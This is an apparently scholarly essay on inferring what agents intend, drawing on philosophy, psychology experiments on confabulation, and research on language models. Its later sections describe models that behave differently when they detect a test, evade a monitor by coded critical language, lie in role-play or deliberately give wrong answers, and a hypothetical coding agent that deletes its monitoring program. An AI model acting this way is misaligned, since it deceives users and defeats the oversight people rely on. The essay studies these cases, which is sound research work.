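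The characters played 17,400 episodes. After removing unsuitable ones, the researchers used 10,338 to train and test programs to guess a character's profile from its behaviour. The programs identified the motivation correctly 98–100% of the time. The best program identified the moral outlook correctly only 34.0% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. An older type of program reached 24%, and making it larger didn't help.

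Starace and Soule call the moral outlooks "belief systems", which could be misleading because they are not beliefs about facts, such as whether a road is closed. The study is closer to a comparison between two kinds of aim, so it doesn't show that aims are easy to infer and beliefs are hard. A character who wants wealth picks up valuables, and one who wants to finish quickly takes few steps, so these motivations almost describe the behaviour. But a character who helps a stranger may be kind, may expect a favour in return, or may be looking for an ally.

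The low figure may also have a less interesting explanation. Starace and Soule suspect that the language model's safety training made it reluctant to play villains properly. In one episode, a warden offers a "chaotic evil" character the chance to abuse prisoners, and the character reports him to the authorities. Such reluctance would make some moral outlooks hard to identify because they would have little effect on what the characters did. Nevertheless, "chaotic evil" was the easiest outlook to identify, at 59.4%, while "lawful neutral" was the hardest, at 23.2%.

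Even the near-perfect result for motivations calls for some caution. The programs learned from thousands of labelled examples and had to choose from only four motivations, all known in advance. People who investigate what an AI agent did in a real incident have neither advantage. The programs also did worse when a different language model played the characters, even though another model acting as judge found those characters equally faithful to their profiles. The programs had apparently learned some things about how Llama plays a miser as well as how misers behave.

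### What it would take to verify an aim by testing

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines verifying an aim in terms of identifiability. A hypothesis about an agent is verifiable by a set of tests if no other hypothesis would give the same possible results with the same probabilities. This is much stricter than asking for good evidence. By this definition, we couldn't verify that the man at the window is a burglar if a locked-out owner could behave in exactly the same way for as long as we watched.

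The paper applies this to agents that may be able to tell when someone is testing them. It proves that no finite set of tests can verify an agent's aims if some other hypothesis agrees with the true one in every test but differs from it elsewhere. This follows almost immediately from the definition, so the theorem's importance depends on whether such hypotheses are realistic. Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which an agent must cross a grid with lava on it. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the bridge, but in actual use the guardrails are missing half the time. Three different agents could pass every test. One always avoids the lava. Another wants to save steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. The third relies on the guardrails to find its way and makes mistakes without them.

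Santos-Grueiro also demonstrated this with a real system by training a small language model to comply when its instructions openly indicated a test. The model complied less reliably when the instructions indicated a test indirectly. This shows that such agents are not hard to make, but it does not show that ordinary training produces them.

More encouragingly, the paper also shows that an agent can behave differently in tests only to the extent that its surroundings contain information about whether it is being tested. The less of this information there is, the smaller the difference can be, and if there is none, the agent's behaviour must be the same on average in tests and in ordinary use. Tests therefore become more informative as they become harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

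By Bayes' rule, passing the tests in the lava example is strong evidence that the agent isn't one that would often have failed them. But if the careful agent and the one that takes shortcuts were both certain to pass, passing doesn't change how likely one is compared with the other. Someone who thought the careful agent a thousand times more likely before the tests should still think so afterwards. Now suppose we remove the guardrails, and that the agent that likes shortcuts would then take one nine times out of ten, while the careful agent never would. If the agent we are testing goes the long way round, the odds that it is the careful one rather than the other rise tenfold. If it does so in three such layouts, the odds rise a thousandfold, provided that nothing else about the layouts tells the agent it is being tested.

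## What an agent's own account of its intention is worth

Removing guardrails, or waiting for a creditor to go abroad, is a slow way to learn what an agent wants. With people, we usually ask. The man at the window can tell us at once that he has locked himself out and is getting into his own house. Philosophers use the term "avowal" for an agent's own statement of what it intends or why it acted.

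### Knowing what one is doing without looking

The man, like the nephew on the road to his aunt's house, does not have to work out what he is doing from what he sees. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, the idea came from Wittgenstein, whose example was how we know the position of our limbs. Someone sitting with her eyes shut can say that her legs are crossed. Anscombe extended the idea to what people do intentionally.

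Anscombe did not think that everything people know about themselves without observation is intentional, since they can also know in this way why they jumped at something. Schwenkler argues in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'* that another idea matters more in her book, that an agent's knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Thomas Aquinas. In his example, Vashti is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Her understanding of what she is doing makes her movements steps in one action and guides them, so if the egg doesn't crack, she hits it harder. An onlooker may know equally well that she is making a soufflé, but his knowledge does not help bring it about.

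This helps explain why Anscombe thought the mistake may be in the action when an agent's statement and her action don't match, as it was for the shopper who had butter on his list and bought margarine. Similarly, a learner driver who says "I'm turning left" and turns the wheel right has made a mistake in performance, not in judgement.

It doesn't follow that the driver knew she was turning left. John McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes, insists that what an agent says expresses knowledge only if it is true in the ordinary way. Anscombe herself raised the difficulty with the example of a man who directs the construction of a building he can't see. He can say what the workmen are putting up because he gave the orders, but if they have ignored him, he is wrong. We can still learn from his statement what he means them to build. So if we only want to know his intention, a false statement about the building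 can be as useful as a true one.

People can also do something intentionally without knowing whether they are succeeding. In an example of Davidson's that Schwenkler discusses, a man is making a stack of carbon copies and can't tell whether he is pressing hard enough to mark the bottom sheets. If he is, he is intentionally making legible copies without knowing it. Schwenkler accepts such cases, and thinks people sometimes have to look to find out what they are doing. But even this man knows what he is trying to do, and his account is worth having for that alone, since anyone else would have to infer it.

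### Whether we can check that someone is sincere

The man at the window may know what he is doing and lie about it. For von Wright, his answer is another act we have to interpret, like an answer from the man in the river. As Hatziioannou explains, the speaker may be lying, or may have misunderstood his situation or our question. The man says "I live here" to inform us if he owns the house, but to make us go away if he is a burglar.

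This need not be circular, even though the obvious way to find out whether he is lying is to find out whether he is a burglar. His aim in speaking to us differs from the intention he is reporting, and we can often get evidence about one without already knowing the other. Suppose a woman tells a colleague that she is going to resign in June. He knows that she would gain nothing by deceiving him, that she told her sister the same thing a month ago, and that she usually does what she announces. He can conclude that she is sincere without first settling whether she intends to resign.

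The colleague still relies on how he has interpreted other things the woman has said and done, so avowals of intention don't provide the independent check that von Wright said we lack. But they add evidence, often of a kind we couldn't get by watching, because the woman may do nothing in April that shows what she plans for June.

Anscombe distinguished two ways in which "I am going to resign" can turn out to be false. The speaker may have been lying, or she may have meant it and not done it. So if she is still in her job months later, we can't conclude that she was lying.

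### Experiments on misreported reasons

People can also be sincere and wrong about why they acted. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

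In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember the pairs, but when the researchers asked why they had thought of Tide, they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked past, and typically within 45 seconds they had tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. For some of them, Maier had first twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All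 of these people said the twirling weight had helped them and the swinging cord had not.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their choices, they usually name a plausible cause, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking people to read a file about a woman, judge how likeable, intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she was, and report how much various facts about her, such as her looks, had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The reports and guesses agreed closely, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were accurate for intelligence, but the reports were inaccurate for the other three judgements, where their correlation with the real influences was between −0.31 and 0.14. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that even a correct report shows self-awareness only if it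 is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong. Their studies also compared groups, so they couldn't show that any particular shopper had chosen a pair because of its position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect mistaken explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

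In 354 such trials, people noticed the swap at the time in only 13%. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Overall, it made no difference whether the two women looked alike. People explained choices they had not made as confidently, and in as much detail, as choices they had made. Some mentioned a feature that only the woman they had not chosen had. This is confabulation, in which someone makes up an explanation and believes it. Others gave reasons that could only have come from the original choice. For example, they praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

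People who don't mention the swap seem to have missed it, rather than noticed it and kept quiet out of politeness. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies found no link between missing the swap and wanting to make a good impression. In their own experiment, 80 people chose between faces on a screen by moving a cursor. When the program only swapped the two faces, people accepted the wrong one in 77% of trials. In other trials, the program dragged the cursor to the wrong place but then showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face 59% of the time, by pressing a button to say that they preferred the other one. They were also less likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again, which politeness doesn't readily explain.

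### Causes of a choice and reasons for it

The shoppers who chose stockings knew that they were choosing stockings and looking for the best pair. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people can know what they are attending to and what they intend when an observer doesn't.

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that the shoppers may not have been wrong about their reasons either. He distinguishes the considerations people act on from whatever makes those considerations appeal to them. He imagines a Professor Moody, who gives lower marks when in a bad mood. Moody's reason for a low mark is that the essay lacks structure, and his mood explains why he thinks it does. Similarly, the position of the stockings may have made them seem finer, and the shopper then chose them for that quality. As Sandis points out, a disease can be the reason for a cow's death without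 being the cow's reason for dying. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the related objection that the experiment asked people about the causes of their decision process, not about the process itself.

This is a good reply if the shoppers thought the right-hand pair was finer before they chose it. If they thought so only when someone asked them to explain, they didn't act on that consideration, and we can't tell from the experiment which happened. The reply also doesn't cover the swapped photographs. Someone who chose a blonde woman and then says he chose her for her dark hair can't be reporting the consideration he acted on.

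But he is wrong about a choice he has already made, after a conjuring trick has given him false evidence about it. Vogel and colleagues' experiment shows how this differs from being wrong about a present intention. People accepted the wrong face only 27% of the time when the program had dragged the cursor away, compared with 77% when the cursor had gone where they sent it. They apparently knew where they had been trying to move it. But many of them lost track of which face they had been trying to reach, and seem to have inferred it from where the cursor ended up.

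People do much better when researchers ask which considerations they weighed. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In some, people made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. The researchers calculated from these choices how much each feature had mattered to each person, and compared the results with what the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, but 0.57 when people chose between films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, were less accurate than that person about how much each feature had mattered. So these self-reports pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

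People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had looked only at the most important one. The researchers had also listed the features themselves, and anybody would recognise them all as reasons for renting a home, whereas a shopper would not recognise "it was on the right" as a reason for buying stockings. We should therefore trust people more about what they took into account than about influences they did not regard as reasons.

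### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It may contain sentences such as "I need to find a cheaper flight", which look like avowals. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Unlike the shoppers' explanations, it comes before the thing it explains, and the model generates its answer partly from this text. The reasoning can therefore help to cause the answer, but so can factors that it doesn't mention.

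Researchers often test this by giving the model a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the hint appears in the model's reasoning.

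*Lie to Me* (2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that a user reads. Models varied a lot, and three showed an extreme gap between the two:

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Across all the model families in the study, chains of thought were less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule.

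These figures affect how much we can infer when the model doesn't mention a hint. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint changed the DeepSeek model's answer. Suppose too that the model mentions hints that change its answer at the rates in the table, and never mentions hints that don't. If the answer doesn't mention the hint, the odds that the hint mattered fall only slightly, from 1:1 to about 0.95:1. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, they fall to about 1:45. So for this model and these hints, the reasoning is far more informative than the answer. We can't assume the same of a different model, or of an influence that the model has been trained not to mention.

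The test can also mislead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that the reasoning may mention a hint only when checking a finished answer that the hint did not influence. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Sandis's account of the stockings suggests how. The professor's opinion might make one line of argument more likely to appear, and that argument might then really lead to the answer. The chain of thought would leave out why the model took that line but correctly describe how the model got from there to the answer.

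*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a 2025 study, similar to the one about homes, that compared the weights models said they used in making choices with the weights they actually used. After the researchers trained two models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations between reported and actual weights were 0.74 and 0.75 on new kinds of choice. But in the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines, a simple statistical method that used only the text given to the model was as accurate as the model's own reports. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, those reports are not evidence of self-awareness, because an outsider with the same information would have been equally accurate.

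*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares explanations of models with Johansson and colleagues' swapped-photograph experiment, and argues that a coherent report is not necessarily an accurate one. The experimenters knew people's explanations were wrong because they had a record of which face each person had chosen. When a model does something unexpected, we usually have no such record of what caused it.

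A chain of thought is still a good source of hypotheses. If it mentions a professor's opinion, we can remove that opinion from the prompt and run the model again, which we might not have thought to do otherwise. If the model gives the same answer as often as before, the opinion made little difference to the answer, even if the model cited it as a reason.

### When an avowal should carry weight

An agent's account of its intention is stronger evidence when the agent has something to lose by giving it. If the nephew admits to his family that he visited his aunt because he wanted her house, he embarrasses himself, and he would have little reason to say this unless he believed it. If he says he went out of love, we learn less, because he would probably say so even if it were false.

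An account is also more credible if the speaker has no motive to mislead us, but the speaker can still be mistaken. The shoppers had nothing to gain by denying that position mattered, and they were still wrong. Both considerations are harder to apply to a language model. It isn't clear what a model would lose by confessing, and if its training rewarded replies that people liked, it may produce a contrite explanation for that reason alone.

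Detail is useful only if we can check it. People described the swapped faces in as much detail as the ones they had chosen. If the man at the window says there is a blue bowl on the kitchen table, he may have seen it through the glass. But if he says there is a gas bill in his name in the second drawer, and there is, he probably lives there.

We can also see how the agent responds to new information. Anscombe held that someone can't be doing one thing in order to bring about another if he accepts that the first won't lead to the second. Suppose the man at the pump says he is poisoning the party chiefs so that better people will govern. We tell him that the whole household left this morning and nobody will drink the water, and he believes us. If he stops pumping or asks where they have gone, that supports what he said. If he carries on at the same pace, he was more likely just doing his job.

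## Whether language models have beliefs and aims that can be attributed

We learn something about the man at the pump whether he stops or carries on, because nobody doubts that he wants something. It is less clear that a language model wants anything. If it has no aims at all, it makes no sense to ask whether it meant to mislead a user, and more evidence won't help. To verify that a system has a particular intention, we need some reason to think it can have intentions.

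### Predictable behaviour and inner states

Interpretationists think behaviour alone can give us reason to attribute beliefs and aims to a language model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a version of this view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025). On this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing it is rational and has them. This is close to Dennett's view, and it makes the question largely empirical, though someone has to decide what "well enough" means.

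Other philosophers also require suitable states inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out conditions that others have proposed for belief. Suppose a route-planning program contains a state that represents the short road as closed. Under these conditions, the state is a belief only if states of that kind are usually right, cohere with one another, take the same form across different subjects, and help determine which route the program gives.

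Researchers often look for beliefs in a language model with a probe, a small program trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether a sentence is true or false. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, so it had not detected truth in general. Later probes have done better, but Friedman and Duede see no consensus on whether models have beliefs. They also point out that a probe may not distinguish believing something from acting as if it were true. A skydiver may repack a parachute as if it were badly folded, without believing that it is, because a mistake would kill her. She would leave it alone if she were packing it for a shop window, though her belief about the folding would be the same. So to tell belief from acting as if something were true, someone who looks inside a model would also have to vary its circumstances and watch what it does.

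Intentions are even harder to attribute to language models. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams on internal states that represent what a model will write several words later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. Like intentions, these states are about something in the future and help bring it about. But after a model has selected "hat" to end the line, the alternative "cat" can still influence what it writes, which Williams takes as a sign that the model isn't fully committed. Friedman and Duede reply that people keep backup plans too. This seems fair, since a traveller may look up trains in case her flight doesn't leave while still intending to fly.

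Some researchers reject attributing beliefs and intentions to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meanings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) find in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. They also describe an argument by Goddu and colleagues that models have no beliefs because they produce language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth.

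Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a useful way of predicting what systems will do that implies nothing about what those systems are really like. Dennett was an interpretationist, so he would give successful predictions much more weight as evidence of beliefs than they do. The predictions are still worth testing, because if they fail, interpretationists will also have to conclude that models lack beliefs.

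### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested such predictions on nine models, using 500 cases from each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and had to consider whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and had to consider whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials from a social science experiment and had to consider whether one group would have a higher average result than the other.

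They put 16 separate questions to the model about each case. Three asked how likely the thing was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these came without further instructions, and the other twelve came in groups of three, like this one:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
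- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

These are the same decision for anyone who only wants the best result on average. The other groups had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%. If a model acts as if the probability of disease is 15%, it should screen the patient at the two lower thresholds but not at the two higher ones, and make the same choices in the matching bets and costs. It should refuse the bet above, for example, because it would lose a quarter of a point on average (0.15 × 4 − 0.85). We should therefore be able to predict all twelve answers from a single number, and make a good guess at the other four.

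A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Smolin and Wilder treated this number as hidden and each answer as an imperfect sign of it. They required the chance of a "yes" to rise with the hidden number, along a simple curve for each question, and fitted the curves on some of the cases. On new cases, they estimated the hidden number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated it from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood.

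For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the curves on two areas and tested them on the third. Giving each model two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

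For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from using all the other answers. So these models' statements about how likely something is are a good guide to what they will decide, at least in questions like these.

By Goldstein and Lederman's standard, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs about such matters. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every figure and still deny that the models have beliefs. The program that contains only a table of routes would also seem to have consistent beliefs if its programmers had filled in the table consistently. But that comparison looks strained, since nobody had written out answers to 16 questions about 1,500 cases in advance.

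We learn much less from the experiment about what the models want. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the instructions supplied the aim by giving a threshold, a cost or a payoff. Following them shows only that a model can act on an aim it is given, as an accountant can minimise a client's tax without caring how much the client pays. The other decision tells us a little more because it came without a threshold. If a model recommends screening whenever it thinks the probability of disease is above 10%, it treats a missed case as nine times worse than an unnecessary test. But we still don't know whether it is trying to protect patients or only to answer as a doctor would.

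A model's aim may be hard to identify even when it seems to depart from its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Suppose one of them puts the chance of disease at 25% and turns down the bet that gains four points or loses one. It may dislike losing points, it may be acting on a probability below 20%, or it may have misjudged the bet. This is the same problem as in the example of the driver and the two roads. Smolin and Wilder avoid it by using the stated probabilities to fix the scale of the hidden number. That seems reasonable for the strongest models, whose decisions changed close to the thresholds in their instructions. This would be a strange coincidence if the probabilities they stated were badly distorted.

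### Habits, role-play and changed beliefs

Aims matter a great deal when we suspect deception, because someone can say something false by mistake but deceives us strategically only if she is trying to make us believe it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers can't test whether a method of detecting strategic deception works, because they lack clear examples of models doing it.

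They adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals in 1986. A stick insect's camouflage is passive deception, because the insect can't turn it off. Conditioned deception is an instinctive or habitual response to a situation. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. In tactical deception, the agent acts because of the effect it expects to have on somebody else's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing.

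A dog's owner can test whether its whining is a tactic by making it obvious that she doesn't believe the dog. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, the whining is probably a habit, because a dog trying to fool her would have reason to try something else.

It can be just as hard to place a model on this scale. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities but penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or training may have left it with a habit of writing critically about certain people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle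 the question.

A model may also be acting a part. In one honesty test, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and that there has been an incident nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which the test would count as dishonest. But it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face calm, as a novelist might, and if it was writing fiction, the lie was its character's and not its own. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write instructions from this test, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have prompted the idea of a test.

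In another case, a user claimed to be making a biological weapon and asked for a one-letter answer to a question about viruses. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. The model may have been trying to deceive the user and was bad at it. More probably, it was trying both to refuse and to obey the instruction to give one letter.

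Instructions can even change what a model believes. If Gemini is told that it is Qwen, a Chinese model, it will answer questions about itself as Qwen, which looks like a lie about something it knows. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim without convincing evidence against it or prompts designed to break through its instructions, but it nearly always dropped roles like the secret service agent when they told it to stop role-playing. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. They think the original instruction probably did change Gemini's belief about which model it was.

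This is plausible, because a model has little other evidence of what it is, and a woman who gives the wrong age because her birth certificate is wrong isn't lying. But Gemini would also keep saying that it was Qwen if it were determined to lie. To decide between these explanations, we would need to find something besides its statements that would be different if Gemini believed that it was Qwen.

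### Two unknowns and very few acts

If we know any two of an agent's belief, aim and action, we can often work out the third. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually take an animal's aim for granted, because we know that animals want food, safety and mates. So when a dog scratches at a cupboard, we can infer that it thinks there is food inside.

Nobody has a similar list for language models. Smith and colleagues compare the suggestion that models want to do whatever reduced their errors in training to the claim that every animal wants to spread its genes. That claim may explain how an animal came to be as it is, but not what it wants when it scratches at the cupboard. So we often have to guess a model's belief and its aim at the same time.

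We also have fewer acts to interpret. The man who said he was going to the theatre contradicted himself by booking a film, but a chatbot mostly just produces more text. If it says in one conversation that a bridge is safe and in another that it isn't, we have no particular reason to treat either statement as its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents, such as models that write and run code, may be easier to interpret because what they do can contradict what they say. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, accepting a bet was at least different from stating a probability, though the model accepted it only in words and could not win or lose anything.

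### Errors that point in no direction

A model may also do something harmful without any steady aim. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how consistent models' errors are. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13, while another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. But the first model's error is all bias, meaning it is always off in the same way, and the second model's is all variance, since its answers are right on average. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

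The researchers tested models that were available in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Larger models' errors were more coherent on easy tasks but not on hard ones. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure for minimising a quantity. As model size increased, these models improved faster at aiming for the right goal than at reaching it reliably.

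These results should make us careful about inferring an aim from a single bad outcome. An agent that deletes a file once in a hundred identical attempts may simply have made a mistake, but if it deletes the file ninety times, we need to explain why.

Variance in a model's errors doesn't show that the model has no aim. A poor archer misses on all sides of a target because she is aiming at it. A model that aimed to fail an exam could choose a different wrong answer on each attempt, and some of its error would count as variance even though its aim stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known target, which limits what we can learn from it about hidden goals.

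Their results may seem to conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder, who found that the most capable models were the most coherent. Part of the difference may be that Smolin and Wilder included newer models. They also measured whether a model's answers to different questions about the same case fitted together, which is a different property. A model could reach a different conclusion each time it thinks about a case and still act consistently on whichever conclusion it has reached.

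### Whose belief or aim it is

Smolin and Wilder found some evidence that this happens. They had two models reason about each case five times and asked for five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the estimates for a case came from which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning were of some use in predicting answers that followed another, but they were generally more useful in predicting other answers that followed the same one.

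It can matter whether we attribute a belief to the trained network behind every conversation, only to the model in one conversation, or to a persona, which is a character that the model presents, such as a helpful assistant. *Fictionalism about Personas* compares three views of what a persona is. According to realism, the model really has the persona's mental states. According to simulationism, the model simulates the persona, and according to fictionalism, the persona is a fictional character that the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism, partly on the grounds that realism can't explain how training would produce the mental states.

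Whether we attribute an aim to the model, to a single conversation or to a persona affects which other behaviour counts as evidence. If the aim belongs to the model, we can start many new conversations and look for it there. If it belongs to one conversation, we can learn only what is usual from the others, just as we can learn little about why one nephew visited his aunt from other nephews' visits. If it belongs to a persona, we should look at conversations in which the model presents the same character.

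Fictionalism may make less difference to an investigation than it seems to. Even if the assistant is only a character, investigators may be able to predict its behaviour from what they know about it, as readers often can with a fictional detective. Its actions, such as sending emails, also have real effects.

### A measure of apparent intention

We can also measure how closely a system's behaviour matches what we would expect if it had a certain aim, without first deciding whether it can have one. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this. It represents the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of possible states together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

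Suppose a cleaning robot has broken a vase. For each position the robot was in, we work out the probability that it would go on to break the vase, given the way it chooses its actions. Call this P. We also work out the highest probability that any robot in the same position could achieve by trying to break the vase (P_max), and the lowest that any robot could achieve by trying to avoid it (P_min). Then:

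- scope of agency = P_max − P_min
- intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 1 if the robot does everything it can to break the vase, and 0 if it does everything it can to avoid breaking it. The scope of agency is how much difference the robot's choices could make.

| | In the open room | In a narrow corridor |
|---|---|---|
| P_min | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| P_max | 0.90 | 0.90 |
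| P for this robot | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Scope of agency | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Intention quotient | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The quotient is higher in the corridor, but the vase would probably have broken there whatever the robot did. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each position by its scope of agency. The robot's overall quotient is (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.90, or about 0.77, which is much closer to the open room's 0.75 than to the corridor's 0.90.

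They tried the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck had blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the average scope of agency was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. They then varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios in all, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, which they counted as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. They compared this car with two other driving programs. One had a quotient of 0.14, and the other had a quotient of 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

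The thresholds, such as 0.75 for a positive finding, are a matter of choice. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, suggests setting them according to the standard of proof, since a criminal court demands more evidence than a civil one. He also explains why an agent that has the aim may have a quotient below 1. Its training may have ended too early, it may be balancing several goals, or its training environment may have differed from its current one. He also uses the quotient to define commitment. Roughly, an agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the outcome is neither hopeless nor almost certain.

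However, a high quotient doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. A car whose only aim is to get home quickly, and which never brakes for anyone, may score nearly as high for hitting pedestrians as a car that aims to hit them. Removing the ice or the truck won't necessarily distinguish the two, because both cars may drive straight on. A better test would be to put the pedestrian slightly to one side of the quickest route and see whether the car swerves towards them.

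The method also leaves out what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say this is one reason the method can give only incomplete evidence of intention. If the car misclassified the pedestrian as a shadow, it might drive exactly as if it were trying to hit someone.

The method would be difficult to apply to a language model that works as an agent. The traffic example needed about 120,000 states, and nobody could list every state of an office computer and everything an agent might write on it. A rough substitute would be to run the agent many times in the same situation, then again with instructions to cause the outcome, and again with instructions to avoid it. If it deletes a file in 30% of ordinary runs, 95% of runs when told to delete it and 5% when told to protect it, its quotient is about 0.28. But this assumes the agent follows those instructions as well as it can, and an agent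 with an aim of its own might not.

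## Finding out why an AI agent did something harmful or forbidden

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has deleted the program that monitors its work. The agent may have thought the program was slowing everything down, or it may have wanted to work unobserved. If it was only confused, the company can prevent a repeat by requiring a person to approve deletions. An agent that wanted to escape monitoring would look for a way around that rule, so the company would need stronger and more expensive precautions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), an essay by AI safety researchers, uses a case like this to introduce model forensics, its name for investigating why a model acted as it did.

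The essay calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intention, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was doing harm. The distinction depends on what the system believed as well as what it wanted. An agent that deletes the monitoring program is misaligned if it knows its user would object, even if it only wants to save time and has no wish to escape anything.

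### Reading the reasoning and changing the situation

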